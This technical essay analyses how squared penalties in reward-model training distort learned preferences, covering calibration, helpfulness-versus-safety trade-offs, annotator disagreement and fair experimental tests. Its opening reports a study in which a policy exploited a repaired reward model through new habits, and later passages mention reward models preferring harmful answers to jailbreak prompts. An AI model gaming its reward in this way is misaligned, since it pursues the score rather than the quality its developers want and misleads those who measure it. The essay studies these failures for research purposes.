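Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model before policy training. They added about 15,000 preference pairs that targeted the habits they had found and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy exploited it through mostly different habits. A squared penalty is also a repair made before policy training, but a less specific one. The experiment didn't test such a penalty, but it is a reason to doubt that any single round of reward-model training will be enough.

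Their set-up also shows why reward scale still matters in current methods. They subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If a squared penalty halved all the reward-model scores, each deduction of 0.5 would count twice as much relative to those scores.

### A fair test

A test of squared penalties should check whether the penalty has any benefit beyond that of a well-chosen β. This requires training reward models on the same preference pairs with several values of λ, including zero, and training policies against each at several values of β. The comparison should use each method's best β, as Coste and colleagues did for their main reinforcement-learning results when they chose the KL weight that gave each method its best final gold score. Comparing every method at the same β would confuse the effect of the penalty with the effect of smaller rewards.

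The gold reward should also be compared at equal KL divergence. Hong and colleagues compared it at equal numbers of training steps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value, and the same technique would work here. If two reward models give the same curve of gold reward against divergence, the penalty has only changed how fast the policy moves along that curve.

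Two extra versions of the plain reward would show where any remaining difference comes from.

| Reward used to train the policy | What the version adds to the one above it |
|---|---|
| Plain reward | |
| Plain reward, divided by a constant to match the spread of the penalised reward | A change of scale |
| Plain reward, passed through an increasing curve to match the distribution of the penalised reward | Uneven shrinkage |
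| Penalised reward | Changes in the order of responses |

After tuning β, the first two should perform about equally. If they don't, the theory of the ideal policy is a poor guide to that training run. If the third does as well as the fourth, developers could get the benefit without a penalty in training by transforming the scores of an existing reward model. The first three must give identical results in best-of-n, so best-of-n is the simplest way to detect useful changes in order.

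Best-of-n also takes less compute to repeat, because every reward model can score the same pool of responses and a single pool gives results for every n up to its size. Even so, Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of A100 processor time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning needs more compute per comparison. Four values of λ, five reward-model seeds and five values of β already require 100 trained policies, before repeating any of them with a new policy seed, and both kinds of seed can change the result. Using small policies would keep the compute manageable.

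The plain reward model also has to fail in the chosen setting, or the penalty has nothing to prevent. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few cases in which increasing n eventually made best-of-n worse, all of them involving writing code. In one of their simulations, a reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and still failed at large n. They recommend checking whether the highest-scoring responses have a higher average true quality than the full set of responses. On held-out data, this check predicted where limiting n would help about as well as ranking accuracy did, so accuracy remains informative, but only the check directly measures the quality of the responses that best-of-n selects.

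The gold reward should come from a model trained on different data from the reward models under test, with a second judge or some human comparisons as a check. The test should continue well past the point where the gold score of the policy trained on the plain reward model peaks. A penalty that raises the peak gives a better policy even if developers always stop at the right time. One that only slows the later decline helps when developers can't measure true quality and so don't know when to stop.

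## Where the penalties distort the learned preferences

Developers can find many of the distortions that squared penalties cause by inspecting the reward model and its training data before training a policy. A gold reward can show that a policy has got worse, but not which preferences the reward model got wrong.

### One win out of one, ninety out of a hundred

Suppose annotators compare each of two responses, A and B, with a reference response whose reward is fixed at 0. A won its only comparison, and B won 90 out of 100. The plain Bradley-Terry loss gives B a reward of 2.20 and A an infinite one. A penalty on the size of the rewards makes both finite, but which is higher depends on how often the loss includes the penalty.

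If the loss adds λr² once for each response, the best reward for a response with n comparisons satisfies

wins − n × σ(r) = 2λr

If every comparison adds its own λr², the right-hand side is n times larger. Dividing by n then gives

win rate − σ(r) = 2λr

in which the number of comparisons no longer appears.

| Loss | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no limit | 2.20 |
| λ = 0.1, once per response | 1.18 | 2.15 |
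| λ = 0.1, once per comparison | 1.18 | 0.92 |

Reward-model training usually adds the penalty once per comparison, because it averages the loss over pairs and penalises the rewards in each pair. A single win then produces a larger reward gap than 90 wins and 10 losses.

The difference is easier to picture with the method in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026), which adds an imaginary player of strength 0 and gives every real competitor ρ wins and ρ losses against it. For strengths near 0, this is almost the same as a squared penalty with λ = ρ/4, added once per competitor. A λ of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.4 of a win and 0.4 of a loss to each record, which turns A's into 1.4 wins and 0.4 losses but barely changes B's. If the penalty is added once per comparison instead, B gets these imaginary games a hundred times, and its record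 becomes 130 wins and 50 losses.

Whether B should come first depends on how much one comparison reveals about the items' strengths. Varin and Firth (2024) explain in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* that adding a squared penalty once per item is equivalent to assuming that strengths follow a normal distribution around zero. For λ = 0.1, this distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If strengths are spread this way, A has about a 30% chance of being better than B, so ranking A first is usually a mistake.

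Varin and Firth's simulations show the benefit of discounting limited evidence. They simulated tournaments of 20 to 60 items, fitted strengths to some of the results and predicted the rest. With 20 items and few results, the unpenalised fit predicted worse than giving every item the same strength. The penalised fit predicted best throughout, though its advantage disappeared as the data grew.

Ranking B first can also be a mistake. If the labels are nearly free of error, for example because a program checks which answer is correct, one win is strong evidence and λ = 0.1 is too high. When λ is below about 0.023, even the once-per-response penalty ranks A first. B's record may also be weaker evidence than it seems, for instance if one annotator supplied all 100 labels.

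If every response has the same number of comparisons, the two versions of the penalty differ only in the value of λ. Many chatbot datasets use each response once, so the distortion arises between kinds of response. For example, a network may have been trained on thousands of business emails but only three Welsh poems. Stopping training early probably helps, because the rewards for rare kinds of response have had fewer updates in which to grow.

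To detect the problem, a developer can group held-out pairs by how many similar pairs the training data contain, then check whether the predictions are too confident in the sparse groups. The developer can also divide each response's penalty by its number of comparisons, retrain, and see which responses change rank. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes an alternative by Firth that needs no λ. Firth's method adds imaginary results according to how strongly each pair influences the fit. In the example, it adds half a win and half a loss per response, giving rewards of 1.10 for A and 2.15 for B.

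### Understated confidence

When every comparison adds its own penalty, a similar equation holds for a response with several opponents:

observed win rate − predicted win rate = 2λ × reward

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a relation of this form in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, with a constant that depends on how the loss is averaged. At the optimum, responses with positive rewards win more often in the training data than the model predicts, and those with negative rewards win less often. The relation holds exactly only if each reward can be set independently of the others.

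A calibration check measures the error by comparing predicted and actual win rates on held-out pairs. If responses that the model gives about an 80% chance of winning actually win 90% of the time, the model understates those preferences. The usual fix is to multiply every reward by the constant that minimises the preference loss on held-out pairs.

The table shows this repair for isolated pairs at λ = 0.1. With equal numbers of 60%, 90% and 99% preferences, the best single multiplier is about 2.03.

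| Actual share preferring A | Penalised prediction | After multiplying by 2.03 | Multiplier this pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 64% | 1.41 |
| 90% | 78% | 93% | 1.77 |
| 99% | 83% | 96% | 2.89 |

The single multiplier corrects only the shrinkage that all the pairs share. It leaves the 60% and 90% preferences overstated and the 99% preference understated.

A curve can do better on isolated pairs. The condition for the best margin, p − σ(m) = λm, gives the original vote share as σ(m) + λm. But the corrected margins are no longer consistent with each other. At λ = 0.1, a margin of 0.8 becomes 1.21 and a margin of 1.6 becomes 4.82. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, the corrected margins add up to 2.42, but correcting A's lead over C directly gives 4.82. No single set of rewards can match all three corrected margins, and a policy needs one reward per response. The curve also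 fails when responses appear in several comparisons, because the same vote share can then produce different margins.

A model that understates the preferences in its training data can still make better predictions. Glickman fitted strengths to the 2025 baseball season, in which each team played 162 games. The plain fit gave Milwaukee, the strongest team, a 79.7% chance of beating Colorado, the weakest. He then chose ρ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some games and finds the value that best predicts them. The chosen value corresponded to 40 imaginary wins and 40 imaginary losses per team, and it reduced Milwaukee's chance to 70.8%.

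An unpenalised reward model may likewise be overconfident on new pairs. Developers can choose λ the way Glickman chose ρ, by scoring held-out pairs on the preference loss alone. Glickman advises holding out whole teams if the aim is to predict results for new ones. For a reward model, the equivalent is to hold out whole prompts or all the responses from one language model.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a reward model ranks responses correctly. If response A has a reward of 1.18 and response B has a reward of 0.92, multiplying both rewards by any positive number leaves A ranked first, even if B is better.

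### Trading helpfulness against a safety cost

Shrinking one reward in a sum changes its weight relative to the others, and the change is hard to undo if the shrinkage is uneven. Suppose a chatbot can give a cautious answer or a more helpful but riskier one, and training subtracts a safety deduction from the riskier answer's reward. The riskier answer has the higher total if its helpfulness reward exceeds the cautious answer's by more than the deduction. The last column of the next table rescales the penalised reward so that a 90% preference has its original value.

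| Share finding the riskier answer more helpful | Lead, plain reward | Lead, λ = 0.1 | Lead, λ = 0.1 and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.24 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.82 |

With a safety deduction of 1.5, the plain reward is higher for the riskier answer at 90% support, while the penalised reward is higher for the cautious one. Rescaling the learned reward restores the original choice in this case, but no single weight restores all the original trade-offs. After the same rescaling, a 60% preference becomes enough to justify the risk at a deduction of 0.45, and a 99% preference is no longer enough at a deduction of 3.

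The plain reward isn't necessarily the right standard either, because a 99% preference shows that annotators agreed but doesn't show that the difference was important. Almost everyone might prefer an answer with a typo fixed, yet the correction wouldn't justify much extra risk.

The penalty also distorts preferences when a learned reward is added to an environment's own reward, because it shrinks only the learned one. If a robot receives 10 points for reaching its goal and a learned reward for keeping clear of people, shrinking the learned reward encourages shortcuts that pass too close to them. Standardising the learned reward before adding it corrects the shrinkage only to the extent that all learned rewards shrink by the same factor.

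Some methods set a limit on average cost instead of subtracting the cost at a fixed weight. Multiplying the helpfulness reward by a constant then affects the best policy within the limit only by changing the reward's balance with the KL penalty. Shrinking the learned cost can still change which policies meet the limit when the threshold is fixed, as in *Safe RLHF*.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mention a way to reduce such side effects. When a loss has terms besides the preference loss, a temperature T can control how decisive the predicted choices are without rescaling the rewards:

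P(A preferred to B) = σ(m/T)

If the reward is r = T × u, the preference loss depends on u and the squared penalty becomes λT²u². With T = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty coefficient on u² is only 0.001, so the model can output rewards a tenth as large with little distortion of their relative sizes. A developer can use T to set the unit for combining rewards and λT² to set the amount of shrinkage.

Testing helpfulness and safety separately would miss errors in the trade-off between them. To find these errors, a developer can collect pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer, and ask people which they prefer overall. After choosing the best weight for each reward model, the developer can compare how often the totals agree with people's choices.

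### Annotators with different aims

So far, p has stood for the share of annotators who prefer a response, whatever their reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when those reasons differ and the training data doesn't record them. It calls the missing information hidden context, which may be who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

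The learned rewards provably rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the available responses. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that each reward can vary freely.

The loss in their proof already contains the squared penalty on size, so no value of λ changes the order. The win-rate equation shows why. Rearranged, it becomes

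observed win rate = predicted win rate + 2λ × reward

If all responses face the same opponents, both terms on the right increase with a response's reward. A response with a higher reward therefore has a higher observed win rate at any λ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, is very valuable to low-income students and a slight nuisance to everyone else. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and including the information is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to each other user. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users would vote against including it.

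Without a penalty, the reward model scores the answer that omits the information 1.39 higher than the one that includes it. A penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces that gap to 0.90. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the ideal policy includes the information 6% of the time under the unpenalised reward and 14% under the penalised one. The penalty makes the policy follow the majority less strongly, with the same effect as raising β to about 0.77 under the unpenalised reward. It can't account for the minority having far more at stake, and it would protect a harmful minority preference just as much.

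Even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the average benefit, because a vote doesn't record how much the outcome matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. In the grant example the distributions differ, because opinions vary far more about including the information than about leaving it out.

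#### Measuring the disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so a moderate score may mean that everyone finds the answer acceptable or that half the annotators love it and half reject it. A squared penalty pulls more scores into that middle range. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. The model's r² is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, and the rest comes from hidden context.

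They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. One version of their model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. They could detect the mixture from this drop without giving the model information about which labels followed which instructions.

They also counted how often ordinary reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table compares this with accuracy on helpfulness labels.

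| Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Another version of the distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their average scores. Ranking them by a pessimistic score, taken from near the bottom of each predicted distribution, cut this to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. A penalty on the size of the scores can't reproduce this, because the size of a moderate score doesn't show whether there was disagreement about the response.

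### When responses face different opponents

The Borda result does not hold if some responses face stronger opponents than others. Suppose a strong response S beats a weak response W 90% of the time. Response A is compared only with S and wins half the time, while response B is compared only with W and wins 80% of the time. All three pairings are equally common. The unpenalised fit accounts for the strength of the opponents and ranks A above B, but the penalty can reverse this order.

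| λ, once per comparison | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | −0.17 |

At λ = 0.1, B ranks first. A heavily penalised reward is roughly proportional to a response's raw win rate minus one half, regardless of which opponents it faced. An ordinary penalty on reward size causes this reversal, whereas the pair-sum penalty causes the one in the chain of three responses.

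The problem could arise when developers collect preferences in rounds. If annotators compare the latest policy's answers only with each other, good answers may win only half the time, while mediocre answers from an early round beat even worse ones. A developer can detect this by retraining with a much smaller λ and checking whether the responses that fall in the ranking faced weaker opponents. A few direct comparisons between early and late answers would settle the doubtful cases.

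Setting λ = 0 doesn't remove all dependence on the comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that annotators notice some differences more easily than others. The log odds of their choices are then the true reward difference multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair. A penalty on size can't distinguish two equally good responses from a pair in which one has a serious flaw that few annotators noticed, because they can both produce a vote near 50–50.

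In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. About 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority is right about every pair. If the three pairs are equally common, the plain Bradley-Terry fit gives B 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. B comes first because annotators easily see that it is better than C but have trouble seeing that it is worse than A. B's average win rate is 64%, against 60% for A, so by the Borda result no penalty on the size of the rewards can correct the order.

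Collecting different comparisons can change the order of the learned rewards even when annotators' preferences stay the same. If annotators compare A with B three times as often as they compare the other pairs, the fit gives A a reward of 1.14 and B a reward of 0.95. Under Xing's approximation for weak preferences, the order changes when they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs.

Near-copies have a similar effect. Adding a copy of C to the example raises B's average win rate to 72% and leaves A's at 60%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate response to the data can substantially change the usual fit with a squared penalty. They also trained small networks to score descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of annotators. Descriptions focused on romance scored highest at first, but descriptions focused on art scored highest after the researchers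 added near-duplicates. When they gave responses with close neighbours less weight in both the preference loss and the penalty, adding near-duplicates left the rewards roughly the same.

#### A test for preferences that no score can fit

In Xing's example, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.0. If each were a difference between two rewards, the sum around the loop would be zero. A non-zero sum that is too large to be sampling noise means that no single set of rewards fits the preferences, with or without a penalty.

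Xing applied this idea to 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the log odds unexplained, measured by weighted squares. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% on average, and would produce a misfit this large less than 1% of the time. The misfit was small, however, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes also came from many people and prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern as uneven attention.

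The test needs repeated comparisons that form loops. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops, so a developer would have to group similar responses or collect extra labels on a small sample. A sum of zero doesn't prove that the rewards are right. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a single score can fit their choices perfectly and still measure quality poorly.

#### Judging decisions instead of rewards

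The preference model can also be wrong for agents that act over many steps, because it normally assumes that people compare the total rewards in two clips. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider how good the agent's decisions were and the situation it ended up in. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other clip, a car on course to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but people would probably prefer the second.

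A reward model that assumes preferences depend on total reward can fit that preference only by giving the second clip a higher total, perhaps by rewarding the scrape itself. A penalty on the size of rewards shrinks this false reward but doesn't correct it. A penalty on jumps in reward between steps could spread the false reward over neighbouring steps, as it does with a correct but sudden reward.

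Knox and colleagues propose a model based on regret, which measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. In their grid-world experiments, it predicted people's choices better than the model based on total reward and led to better policies. Developers can compare the two models by fitting both and measuring the preference loss on held-out choices. If regret predicts the choices clearly better, adjusting λ in the total-reward model is unlikely to solve the problem.
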